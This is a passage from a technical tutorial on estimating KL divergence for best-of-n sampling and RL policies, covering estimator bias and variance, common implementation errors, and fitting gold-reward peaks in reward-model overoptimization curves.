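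They proved that every such value lies between 0 and log n − (n−1)/n, so the estimate never exceeds the formula. They did not prove that the estimate's average is at least K, but they conjecture it and report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases agree. If the conjecture failed somewhere, the estimator would place a point too far to the left. The average of log((1−(1−ε)ⁿ)/ε) over winners is a proven upper bound on K, for anyone who needs a guarantee. It works well when the winner repeats often but is almost a nat too high when it doesn't, so the smaller of this average and the formula is a better choice.

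The estimator is close to the true divergence on the examples above. With two equally likely responses, it gives 0.50 nats at n = 4, where the true value is 0.46, and 0.67 at n = 8, which matches the true value to two decimals. With five responses and n = 1,000, its average is 1.82, which also matches to two decimals.

The second example also shows that the estimate has high variance. A common response wins in 90% of runs, giving an estimate of 1.39 nats, and the rare response wins in the rest, giving 5.91 nats. The standard deviation is 1.3 nats. A handful of runs could easily miss the rare response and give an estimate 0.4 nats too low.

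Averaging M independent winners divides the standard deviation by √M, so the number of winners needed to bring the error below a target s grows like 1/s². Beirami and colleagues conclude that it need only grow like log n·log(1/s), but that doesn't follow from their bound of log n on the standard deviation. Each winner's value lies between 0 and the formula, so the standard deviation is at most half the formula, or 2.95 nats at n = 1,000. In the worst case, a standard error of 0.1 nats takes about 870 winners. An experiment with 1,000 prompts has that many, even with one pool per prompt. At smaller n, the subset weights from the previous section reduce the noise further if d_n, evaluated at the probability of each response in the pool, replaces that response's gold reward.

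### Counting copies of the winner

The estimator needs log-probabilities, which a stored pool of responses may lack. The proxy scores alone are enough to put a ceiling on K.

The idea comes from work on soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probabilities proportional to e^(β·reward) and approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds its KL divergence using only n, β and the range of the rewards. For ordinary best-of-n this bound becomes log n, almost a nat looser than the formula. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) derives a tighter bound that depends on the pool: log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, averaged over pools. In tests with eight possible responses, where the true divergence could be computed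 exactly, this bound tracked it closely whether the rewards favoured common or rare responses.

For ordinary best-of-n, the selection probabilities are equal among the draws that share the top score and zero for the rest. If m draws share it, counting the winner, the entropy is log m. So

K ≤ log n − (average of log m).

When the winner always appears only once among the n draws, m is 1 and the right-hand side is log n, which is a looser bound than the formula. When the winner repeats many times, the right-hand side is much tighter than the formula. In the two-response example at n = 64, about 32 draws share the top score, and the bound is 0.70 nats, compared with 0.69 for the true K and 3.17 for the formula.

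The same count limits how wrong the formula can be, through a step in Beirami and colleagues' proof of the upper bound on the gap. Within a stretch of quantiles from a to b, the winner's density relative to a uniform one is highest at b, where it equals n·bⁿ⁻¹·(b−a)/(bⁿ−aⁿ). The KL divergence within the stretch is at most the logarithm of this ratio. The ratio also happens to be the average number of draws that land on that response when it wins. Averaging over winners gives

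gap ≤ log(average of m).

If one draw has the top score in 95% of pools and two draws share it in the rest, m averages 1.05 and the formula is at most 0.05 nats too high. This bound is also 0.05 nats for 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, where the bound from all coincidences was 200 nats.

### When to trust the formula

The formula is accurate when responses are long and varied. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻³¹, so no feasible n will produce it twice. The formula overstates K when the proxy favours short or near-deterministic answers. Five tokens at 0.9 each have a total probability of 0.59, and if such an answer is the best one, K never rises above 0.53 nats, however large n is. The formula is also unreliable for factual questions, multiple-choice items, pass/fail scoring and low sampling temperatures. At temperature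 zero every draw is the same, so K is zero for any n.

A count of duplicates shows which case holds for a given set of prompts:

1. For each prompt, count the pairs of draws in the pool that have the same proxy score. Comparing scores catches repeated responses as well as different responses that tie. Rounded scores create ties that the unrounded ones would not have, so compare the scores that the selection step actually used.
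2. Average the count over prompts and multiply by four. The result estimates the upper bound 2n(n−1)·Σ π₀(y)², because a pool of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. If it is below the error the plot can tolerate, the formula is safe. Ten matching pairs across 200 pools, for example, give 0.05 pairs per pool and a gap of at most about 0.2 nats.
3. If the result is too large, count only the draws that share the top score in each pool, and take the logarithm of the average. If this is small, the formula is still safe.
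4. If both are large, plot the estimator instead, or log n minus the average of log m where no log-probabilities exist.

The number of pairs grows with n², so a pilot with pools of 100 can show early that matching pairs will be common in a run at 1,000. If the pilot averages one matching pair per ten pools, the full run will average about ten per pool, which is enough to make step 2 uninformative and step 3 necessary. The pilot can't replace step 3, because a larger pool may find a rarer and better response that does not repeat.

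A few prompts can dominate the average in step 3. Suppose 199 prompts out of 200 have a winner that never repeats, and on the last one all 1,000 draws are identical. The formula is wrong only on that last prompt, by 5.9 nats, which moves the average K by 0.03. But the average of m is about 6, and its logarithm, 1.8 nats, greatly overstates the error. It is better to set such prompts apart and compute their K separately.

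A mixed set of prompts can also produce large errors that are easy to miss when skimming the responses. If half the prompts ask for essays and the other half are trivia questions with a K near 0.1, the true average at n = 1,000 is about 3.0 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. Leaving the trivia out of both the gold-reward average and K would correct the axis, but it would also change the population that the curve describes. To keep both kinds of prompt, an experimenter can plot a separate curve for each, using the formula for the essays and the estimator for the trivia.

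## Estimating the KL divergence of an RL policy from samples

RL has no formula for the KL divergence K like the one for best-of-n sampling. The learning rate, the reward model, the prompts and any penalty on divergence all affect how far the policy moves in a given number of training steps, so an experimenter has to measure K at each checkpoint.

We also can't compute K exactly by summing over every possible response, because a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect an efficient exact method for neural language models, since the problem is already hard for some much simpler models.

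In RL, we can compute the exact probability of any one response. We can sample responses from π, run each through both models, add up the token log-probabilities under each, and subtract the other model's total from π's. This gives one log-ratio per response.

### Three estimators

L denotes the log-ratio of a sampled response. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three quantities whose sample averages can each estimate K.

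| Estimator | Formula | Average over responses from π |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | L | K |
| k2 | L²/2 | close to K when K is small, too high when it is large |
| k3 | L + e^(−L) − 1 | K |

k1 is the definition of K with a sample mean in place of the full average. Its weakness is noise at small distances. When the two policies are close, nearly half the log-ratios are negative, and the estimate is what remains after positive and negative values cancel.

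k2 is never negative. To see why it works for small steps, take the policy from the first section, π = π₀·(1 + ε·h). Its log-ratio is approximately ε·h, so the average of L²/2 is approximately ε²·Var(h)/2, which is also the leading term of K. Beyond that leading term they part ways.

k3 corrects k1 with a term that averages to zero. Since e^(−L) is π₀(y|x)/π(y|x), its average over responses from π is the sum of π₀ over all responses, which is 1. Adding e^(−L) − 1 therefore leaves the average at K. When L happens to be low, e^(−L) is high, and the two fluctuations partly cancel. k3 is never negative either, because e^(−L) is always at least 1 − L.

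Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. At K = 0.005 nats, a single k1 value had a standard deviation of 20K, compared with 1.42K for k2 and k3, and k2 was only 0.2% too high. At K = 0.5, k2 was 25% too high, and the standard deviation was 1.7K for k3 and 2K for k1. He concluded that k3 was strictly better than k2. He discusses KL as a training diagnostic, where the steps are small. Overoptimization plots extend to 10 nats or more, where the ranking of the estimators changes.

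### A model calculation at several nats

Suppose that the log-ratio L is normally distributed over responses from π, which is a reasonable starting point if L is the sum of many small token terms. Its mean is the KL divergence K by definition. If its variance is V, the average of e^(−L) is e^(−K+V/2). This average must be 1, so V = 2K. The model reproduces all of Schulman's figures, because the log-ratio of two normal distributions with equal variance is exactly normal.

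With m responses, the standard error of k1 is √(2K/m). The average of k2 is K + K²/2. The variance of a single k3 value is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K, which is smaller than the 2K of k1 only when K is below about 0.63 nats. For m = 1,000:

| K (nats) | Standard error of k1 | Average of k2 | Standard error of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
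| 10 | 0.14 | 60 | about 700 |

At 10 nats, k1 is off by about 1%, k2 is six times too large, and k3 is useless. An experimenter who plots k3 would rarely notice, though, because almost no run shows an error of 700. The average of e^(−L) is 1 only because of responses with L near −10, which π₀ produces routinely and π produces about four times in a million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the average comes out near 0.1 instead of 1, and k3 is about 0.9 nats too low, with a spread that looks modest. If one such response does turn up, it adds 22 nats to the estimate.

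Amini and colleagues observed a similar effect in real models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and compared the estimators. k1 estimated K at 6.76 nats and k3 at 6.28, but k3's standard deviation was 16 times as large, and its variance appeared unbounded on some prompts. They attribute the large variance to negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the tuned model almost never wrote. They attribute k3's lower average to numerical instability, though a sample with too few negative reviews would also lower k3 by up to a nat.

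They also tried multiplying the correction term e^(−L) − 1 by the coefficient that reduces the variance most, instead of 1. This brought the average back to 6.76, but the estimate was no more precise than k1. In the normal model the best coefficient is 2K/(e^(2K) − 1), which is about 0.00002 at 6.76 nats, so the adjusted k3 is almost identical to k1.

Their k1 results are also consistent with the normal model. With one response per prompt, the average over the 512 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats across repetitions, which matches the model's √(2 × 6.76/512) ≈ 0.16.

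That agreement won't hold for every policy. When π is π₀ restricted to a subset of responses, every log-ratio is the same, so k1 has no variance. Under best-of-n, the log-ratio has variance ((n−1)/n)², which is below 1 for any n. An RL policy that behaves more like hard selection should therefore have a smaller error than √(2K/m). The formula is useful for planning a sample size, but error bars on a plot should come from the spread of the sampled log-ratios.

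Variation in K between prompts also adds noise. If K has a standard deviation of 5 nats across prompts around a mean of 10, an estimate from 1,000 prompts with one response each has a standard error of 0.21 nats instead of 0.14. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the noise from response sampling, so for a fixed number of responses it is better to use more prompts.

### Adding up token by token

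k2 and k3 become useful again at large K if we apply them to each token and add the results. Suppose a divergence of 10 nats is spread evenly over 200 tokens, or 0.05 nats each, and the normal model holds for every token independently. The sum of token-level k3 values then has a standard error of 0.03 nats at m = 1,000, compared with 0.14 for k1. Token-level k2 averages 10.25 nats, which is 2.5% too high.

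Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the token-level sums of k1 and k3 both average to K when the responses come from the policy being measured. For k1, the token values add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the token-level and whole-response estimates are identical.

Token-level k3 beats k1 only when the divergence is spread evenly enough that no single token carries more than a fraction of a nat, which can be checked from the token log-ratios. Suppose RL raises the probability of a policy's opening token from 0.0001 to 0.99. The exact divergence at that position is 9.1 nats, but k2 averages 42. k3 returns 8.2 nats in 99 responses out of 100 and about 94 in the other one, and its standard deviation is six times that of k1.

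Anyone reading KL values from a training log should check which estimator produced them. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, used the log-ratio of the whole response in its penalty, while GRPO, the predominant RL algorithm for reasoning models, uses k3 on single tokens. Much recent work on these estimators concerns such penalties, where the gradient matters as well as the value. Shah and colleagues tested four ways to build k1 or k3 into training and found that only adding k1 to the reward gave the correct gradient. Adding k3 to the reward made training collapse, wholly or in part, at every penalty strength they tried. Only the value matters for the KL axis, so a run can train with one estimator and plot another.

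### Exact divergence at each token

A sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the divergence between the two next-token distributions, but both models compute those distributions in full when they score a response. Amini and colleagues sample a response from π, compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, and add the results to get the token-by-token sum from the first section. This is called Rao-Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its exact average given what came before. The only remaining randomness is in which preceding tokens the policy wrote.

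On the film-review models, the estimator gave the same 6.76 nats as k1, with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.16. Its variance is about half as large, so it needs roughly half as many responses for the same precision. The estimate is also never negative, because every term is a KL divergence. In separate RL runs, Amini and colleagues used this estimator to plot K during training and report the same overall trend with k1. The lower variance helps most when responses take a lot of compute to generate or there are many checkpoints to evaluate.

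They also state a theorem that the variance of the token-by-token estimate can never exceed that of k1. This seems to be wrong, because the proof fails to account for correlations between tokens. Suppose π₀ writes two binary digits, with all four pairs equally likely, and π is the same policy with the pair 11 removed. Each remaining pair has a log-ratio of log(4/3), or 0.29 nats, so k1 gives K exactly from a single response. The token-by-token total is 0.06 nats when the first digit is 0 and 0.75 when it is 1. Its mean is 0.29, as it should be, but its variance is above zero, while the variance of k1 is zero. Policies close to hard selection may behave this way. One scoring pass yields both estimates, so computing both and comparing their standard errors takes little extra computation.

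Full distributions take up a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. For 1,000 responses of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one model's log-probabilities fill 80 gigabytes at four bytes each. Processing a few responses at a time and keeping only the totals avoids this. Zhang and Ba developed an alternative for training that computes the exact sum over the policy's k most likely tokens, draws one token from the rest, and adds its log-ratio multiplied by the total probability of the tokens outside the top k. The estimate is unbiased for any k.

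### Negative estimates and the square root

The sample mean of k1 can be negative even though K cannot. In the normal model, the chance of this is more than 1% only when K·m is below about 11. With 1,000 responses, that means K is below 0.011 nats, which happens in the first few steps of training. A negative estimate later in training almost certainly comes from an error in the code, and the next part of this section lists the most common ones.

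k1 relies on positive and negative log-ratios cancelling, so replacing the negative ones with zero before averaging inflates the estimate near the origin. At a true K of 0.01 nats, the average of the clipped log-ratios is 0.06. It is better to plot the early points with their error bars on a linear scale, or to use token-level k3 or the exact token sums, which are small and positive at those points.

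The published curves use d = √K, and taking the square root of a noisy estimate of K adds a downward bias. The square root curve flattens as K grows, so an underestimate lowers d by more than an equal overestimate raises it. If the true K is 0.5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average estimate of d is 0.67, while the true d is 0.71.

For k1 under the normal model, the bias is about −1/(4md) and the standard error of d is about 1/√(2m). At m = 1,000, the standard error is 0.022 everywhere on the axis, which makes points easier to compare. The bias at 10 nats is −0.0001, which is negligible when d is the square root of a single KL estimate from 1,000 responses.

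Taking square roots before averaging makes d too small when K varies across prompts, even if every K is known exactly. Suppose K is 10 nats for half the prompts and 0 for the other half. The average K is 5, so d is √5 ≈ 2.24, but the average of the square roots is 1.58. Averaging √K over training batches causes a similar but smaller error. The program should average the log-ratios over all responses and prompts first, then take one square root.

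### Errors in the code and how they look

The errors below are systematic, so a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Several produce numbers that look entirely normal.

The log-ratio averages to K only if the responses are sampled from the same distribution π that is used to compute the log-ratio. Generation functions often apply a temperature (which sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution) or top-p sampling (which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability p), while the scoring pass uses the unmodified distribution. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* gives a related setting, top-k sampling, as a cause of negative KL. Suppose that at one position π₀ gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while π gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.047 nats. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, the log-ratio is log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 every time. Over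 100 such positions, the estimate is −18 nats instead of 4.7.

RL often makes a policy more sharply peaked than π₀, in which case a low sampling temperature biases the KL estimate upward rather than downward. At step zero the two policies are identical, so every log-ratio is zero under any sampler, and a correct first point doesn't show that the sampling is right. Sampling at temperature one with no truncation avoids the bias. If the experiment concerns another temperature, both models' logits must be divided by that temperature before computing log-probabilities. Applying the same top-p rule to both models doesn't work, because π may sample a token that the truncated π₀ excludes, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

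A limit on response length can lower the KL estimate. Suppose π differs from π₀ only in when it stops: π₀ ends the response with probability 0.01 at each token, for an average of 100 tokens, and π with probability 0.002, for an average of 500. K is 2.4 nats. If generation stops at 200 tokens, two-thirds of the responses from π are unfinished and the estimate is 0.8 nats. That is the correct KL divergence for truncated responses, and it belongs on the axis if the gold reward model scored the same truncated text. Otherwise the point is plotted too far left. Signs of this problem are a K that rises when the limit is raised and a growing share of responses that never reach the end marker. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of unfinished responses, which may make them rarer but doesn't correct the divergence of those that remain.

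The sum should include the log-ratio of the end marker, which is a token like any other. Leaving it out in the same example turns 2.4 nats into 4.0, because the sum keeps the positive log-ratios from not stopping earlier but drops the negative one from stopping late. The opposite mistake is to include the padding that follows the marker in a batch, which makes K change when the same responses are scored alongside longer ones.

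The ceiling from the first section can reveal that a per-token mean was reported as a total. A K of 0.05 nats allows the proxy reward to rise by at most 0.32 standard deviations (provided the reward has no fat tails), so if the log shows that K and a rise of two standard deviations, something is wrong. Multiplying the per-token mean by the average response length gives the correct K only if the mean was computed by dividing all the nats in the batch by all the tokens. Suppose one response of 100 tokens has 0.01 nats per token and another of 500 tokens has 0.03. Their totals are 1 and 15 nats, so K is 8. Averaging the two rates and multiplying by the mean length of 300 gives 6.

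Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prescribes averaging over samples from the model in training. Averaging log π₀ − log π over responses from π₀ instead reverses the direction of the KL divergence. This error is easy to miss early in training, when the two directions are close, and in the normal model they are equal at every distance. Late in training, a few responses tend to dominate the reversed average.

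A related mistake is to score responses from a dataset instead of the policy's own. Methods such as direct preference optimization learn from fixed pairs of responses, so the log-probabilities available during training are for those responses. If the dataset resembles what π₀ writes, the average of log π − log π₀ is close to −KL(π₀‖π), and the negative sign reveals the error. With k3 there is no negative sign to reveal it. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result on tokens from any source other than the policy is still a non-negative divergence, but it estimates neither KL divergence. In the normal model with 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens, token-level k3 on responses from π₀ averages 11.0 nats, close enough to the true 10 to pass unnoticed.

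Stale responses are a milder version of the same fault. RL systems often generate a batch, update the policy several times on it, and sometimes keep generating with old weights while training continues. If π_old wrote the responses and the program scores them with the current π, the average log-ratio is

KL(π_old‖π₀) − KL(π_old‖π),

which is less than the divergence of the old policy, let alone the current one. The reading lags during fast training and catches up when training slows. Amini and colleagues describe a variant in open-source implementations of PPO, another common RL algorithm. These weight each response by π/π_old but take the log-ratio from the old policy, and the average falls short of K by KL(π‖π_old).

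Weighting the current log-ratios by π/π_old would remove the bias. But each weight is a product of token-level ratios over the whole response, and Shah and colleagues warn that this makes the weights very noisy for long responses. If the log-weights are normal too, and the policies are one nat apart, 1,000 stale responses have an effective sample size of about 135. For a plot, it is simpler to save checkpoints and draw new responses from each.

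Finally, the estimate of K depends on the prompts used. A policy may have moved further from the initial policy on the prompts it trained on than on new ones, and repeated passes over the same prompts should widen the difference. If K comes from the training batches and the gold reward from held-out prompts, each plotted point combines measurements of the policy's behaviour on different prompts. Measuring K on both sets shows how large the discrepancy is. It is safest to draw one set of responses to held-out prompts at each checkpoint and compute the gold reward, the proxy reward and K from those responses.

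### Checking the code on a policy of known K

Shah and colleagues tested their estimators on a model small enough to calculate K exactly. The model writes strings of zeros and ones, and the probability that the next digit is a one depends only on how many ones it has already written. K is then the sum, over every position and count, of the divergence between the two next-digit distributions, weighted by the probability of having that count at that position. These probabilities fit in a short table.

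In the simplest case, the probabilities don't depend on the count. For each of 200 digits, π writes a one with probability 0.6 and π₀ with probability 0.5, so K is 4.03 nats. The table gives each estimator's average result with correct code and with one of the errors above.

| What the code does | k1 | Token-level k3 | Exact token sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 4.03 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
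| Stops after 100 digits | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Reports the mean per digit | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Scores responses from π₀ | −4.08 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Samples π at temperature 0.5, scores at 1 | 11.5 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Computes KL(π₀‖π) | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |

With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 0.09 nats for k1 and 0.002 for k3. The more precise estimators are less sensitive to a wrong sampler because they barely depend on which digits it picked. The fourth and fifth rows look wrong only in the k1 column. The reversed direction isn't visible in any column because the KL divergence between 0.6 and 0.5 is nearly the same both ways, so detecting it requires a more lopsided example.

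A full check goes from the trivial case to the real policy:

1. Score π₀ against a second copy of itself, loaded the way the program loads a checkpoint. Every log-ratio should be zero to within rounding. Anything else points to a different prompt format, a different numerical precision or padding in the sum.
2. Run the estimator code on the two-digit model above and compare it with the table.
3. Plant a known change in the real model. Pick a first token to which π₀ gives a probability of about 0.01, and raise it to 0.9 in both generation and scoring, shrinking the other first tokens in proportion. Leave every later token alone. K is then 3.82 nats for that prompt, from a single sum over the vocabulary, while the reversed direction gives 2.22. With 1,000 responses the standard error of k1 is about 0.06. All log-ratios after the first token should be zero.
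4. On each trained checkpoint, compute k1 and the exact token sums from the same responses. Both average to K, so their difference should be zero to within its standard error, which is roughly that of k1. A larger gap means that the responses did not come from the policy the program scored.
5. Raise the length limit, and measure again on a different set of held-out prompts. The fourth step cannot detect truncation or an unrepresentative set of prompts, because both estimates shift together.

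The fourth step takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. At 10 nats with 1,000 responses, it would detect a sampling mismatch that shifts k1 by half a nat, because the difference would be more than three standard errors from zero. It would miss a shift of 0.1 nats, but that is smaller than the noise already in k1.

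## Locating the gold-reward peak on a KL axis

An experimenter can locate the gold-reward peak by taking the highest measured point, or by fitting a curve to all the points and calculating its maximum. Gao and colleagues fitted curves, with one formula for best-of-n and another for RL. Both formulas give the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence K. The scores are shifted so that π₀'s average is zero and scaled so that the gold reward has a variance of one.

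### The two fitted curves

For best-of-n the formula is

gold reward = d(α − βd),

and for RL it is

gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the proxy reward model. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that distance the factor α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd.

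| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Peak position d | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Peak height | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Example constants | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 0.6, β = 0.25 |
| Peak K in the example | 4.0 nats (n ≈ 147) | 16.4 nats |
| Peak height in the example | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| K where the gold reward is back to zero | 16 nats | about 120 nats |

The example constants are round numbers chosen for illustration. They give two peaks of nearly the same height at very different K. The next section explains why RL tends to need more KL.

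The two formulas use the same letters for different things. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the origin, while in the RL formula it is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero. Comparing a best-of-n α with an RL α therefore doesn't show which optimizer starts off better. A plot caption in Gao and colleagues' appendix also gives α/2β as the maximum gold score of best-of-n, but under their formula α/2β is the position of the peak. In the example, the peak is at d = 2 and the maximum score is 1.

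The RL formula cannot be right close to the origin, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, as Gao and colleagues point out. If the gold reward has a variance of one and no fat tails, the ceiling from the first section limits the gain to √2·d. The example RL curve exceeds that limit only below d = 0.04, or about 0.0015 nats, a region too small to see on a plot.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports two alternatives to its RL formula, d(α − β log d), that have a finite slope at the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gave substantially worse extrapolation. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), has an extra constant to fit. It equals the best-of-n formula when γ = 1 and approaches the RL formula as γ shrinks towards zero. The best RL fits had a small γ, so the paper kept the logarithm.

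### How precisely a fit locates the peak

The height of a peak is much easier to measure than its position, because the curve is nearly flat near the peak. If s is a point's distance d divided by the peak's distance, the height at that point, as a fraction of the maximum, is s(2 − s) for every best-of-n curve of this form and s(1 − log s) for every RL curve. The example best-of-n curve is within 1% of its maximum from 3.2 to 4.8 nats, so any n between about 70 and 340 is nearly as good as the best value, 147. The example RL curve is within 1% from 12 to 22 nats. That 1% is 0.01 standard deviations of gold reward here, and sampling noise with a thousand prompts can easily be larger.

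The fitted peak position is also sensitive to errors in α and β, especially for RL. If α/β is 10% too high, K at the best-of-n peak is 21% too high. The RL formula has this ratio in an exponent, so the same 10% error moves the example RL peak from 16.4 to 26.6 nats.

The peak is hardest to locate when the data stop before it. Two RL curves with α = 0.6 and β of 0.25 and 0.20 differ by only 0.07 in gold reward at 4 nats, but the first peaks at 16 nats and the second at 55. An experimenter who trained only to 4 nats would need gold scores with very little noise to tell which curve the run was on.

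A best-of-n sweep can stop too early and still look complete. At n = 64 the example curve has reached 0.99 and its slope has fallen from 1 to about 0.1, so the plot looks like a plateau. The sweep must reach 1.73 times the peak's K, which is 6.9 nats or n ≈ 2,800, to show the gold reward falling 10% below its maximum. By the rule of thumb from the second section, that takes a pool of about 11,000 responses per prompt. For RL the factor is about 2.2 instead of 1.73, so the example run would have to continue to 36 nats.

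### What the fits predicted

In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward model. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both optimizers. For RL, they could use the same α for every proxy size and let only β change. By the peak formula, a larger proxy then moves the RL peak to a higher KL and a higher gold reward. With α = 0.6, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak gold reward from 1.01 to 1.48.

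The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is the test mentioned in the second section, where it correctly predicted the gold reward between 6 and 10 nats before Gao and colleagues had any data there. The example curve falls from 0.95 to 0.66 over that range, so a formula with the wrong curvature would have been visibly wrong. The evidence for the RL formula is weaker because, although they also fitted it to low-KL data and extrapolated, they had chosen it after seeing the whole RL range.

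They then varied the policy size while holding the proxy at 12 million parameters. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both. The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. They had expected the larger policy to peak earlier. The matching peaks are some evidence that K is a good coordinate within one method, since the larger policy covered less KL in the same number of training steps and would have peaked later on a step axis. The evidence is limited because they tried only two policy sizes, and on curves this flat, two peaks a fifth apart in K could easily look the same.

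Penalizing KL divergence during RL didn't change the gold reward at a given K either. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a smaller K, much like stopping early. A run with a strong penalty may therefore never reach the peak, so its flat gold reward isn't evidence that it resists overoptimization. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend heavily on training settings.

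"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also uses the RL formula to estimate how gold reward changes when developers collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy k times during optimization. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up to d, the final gold reward rises by βd·log k. The peak then occurs at k times the distance and is k times higher. For the example curve with k = 2, the peak is a gold reward of 2.03 at 66 nats. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, and the paper does not test it.

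### What a change of axis can and cannot move

If every point on a curve gets a new horizontal coordinate that always rises with the old one, the peak is still the same policy with the same gold reward, and only its position on the axis changes. Most disputes over how to compute KL for a single curve are about this kind of relabelling.

The example best-of-n peak is at n = 147, which is 4.0 nats by the formula log n − (n−1)/n. The same peak is at 5.0 if the axis is log n, and at 5.8 if the 4.0 nats are converted to bits. RL logs can produce much larger shifts. If the log-ratio is normally distributed, the estimator k2 applied to whole responses averages K + K²/2, where K is the true KL. This would move the example RL peak from 16.4 to about 150 nats without changing which checkpoint is best.

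The best-of-n formula can overstate the true K, and this error can also act as a relabelling of the KL axis. Suppose half the prompts have only two equally likely responses, so their true K levels off at 0.69 nats, and the formula is accurate on the other half. Suppose also that the gold reward, averaged over all prompts, follows the example curve.

| n | K by the formula | True average K | Gold reward |
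|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.30 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 5.35 | 0.66 |

The peak moves from 4.0 to 2.35 nats and keeps its height and its n, but the shape of the curve changes. A best-of-n formula with its peak at 2.35 nats and a height of 1 gives 0.74 at n = 60,000, where the actual gold reward is 0.66. If d(α − βd) fits the points well on one axis, it will generally fit them less well on the other, so a good fit supports the formula only together with the axis used. The values of α and β, and how steeply a curve appears to fall after its peak, also depend on the axis.

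Relabelling the axis becomes a problem when an experimenter compares two curves whose axes are wrong in different ways. The best-of-n formula assigns the same KL divergence, K, to every proxy at a given n, but the true K depends on which responses the proxy ranks highest. If one proxy gives its top scores to stock answers that repeat in the pool and another to long, varied ones, both might peak at n = 147 while their true peaks are at 2.35 and 4.0 nats. It would then be wrong to conclude from the shared n that both peak at the same KL divergence.

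### Changes that are not relabellings

Some errors in K put the points in the wrong order. Suppose an RL run logs mean KL per token and the responses get longer during training. A checkpoint with 10 nats of KL over 200 tokens is plotted at 0.05, and a later one with 14 nats over 350 tokens is plotted at 0.04, to the left of the earlier one. The curve then doubles back, so a formula fitted to it means little.

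Averaging separate per-prompt curves at equal K produces points that don't correspond to any checkpoint, because a single checkpoint has moved further on some prompts than on others. For example, suppose an RL policy always moves four times as many nats on half the prompts as on the other half, and each prompt's gold reward is d(1 − d/4), where d is the square root of that prompt's KL. Averaging at equal K gives a peak of 1.00 at 4 nats. The best real checkpoint has moved 5.76 nats on one half and 1.44 on the other, and it earns 0.90 at an average of 3.6 nats. The averaging method therefore changes the peak's height as well as its location. Reaching 1.00 would require a different stopping point for each kind of prompt.

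When responses repeat in best-of-n, matching K across prompts requires a different n for each prompt, and some prompts have no policy at the chosen K. In the table's example, prompts with two possible responses drop out of the average above 0.69 nats, so the left and right parts of the curve would describe different sets of prompts. Averaging gold reward and K separately over prompts at each n, or at each checkpoint, avoids this.

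Random noise in K makes a fit less precise, but it has little effect near the peak. An error in d changes the fitted reward by the error times the slope, and the slope at the peak is zero. In the normal model of the previous section, 50 responses give d a standard error of 0.1, so the measured KL of an RL checkpoint at 16.4 nats would typically fall between 15.6 and 17.3. That range is narrow compared with the flat top of the example curve, which runs from 12 to 22 nats. Noise in the gold scores is therefore the larger obstacle to locating the peak, and extra computation is usually better used to reduce it.

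### Peaks without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. These methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate proxy. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference, multiplied by a penalty strength, serves as the reward.

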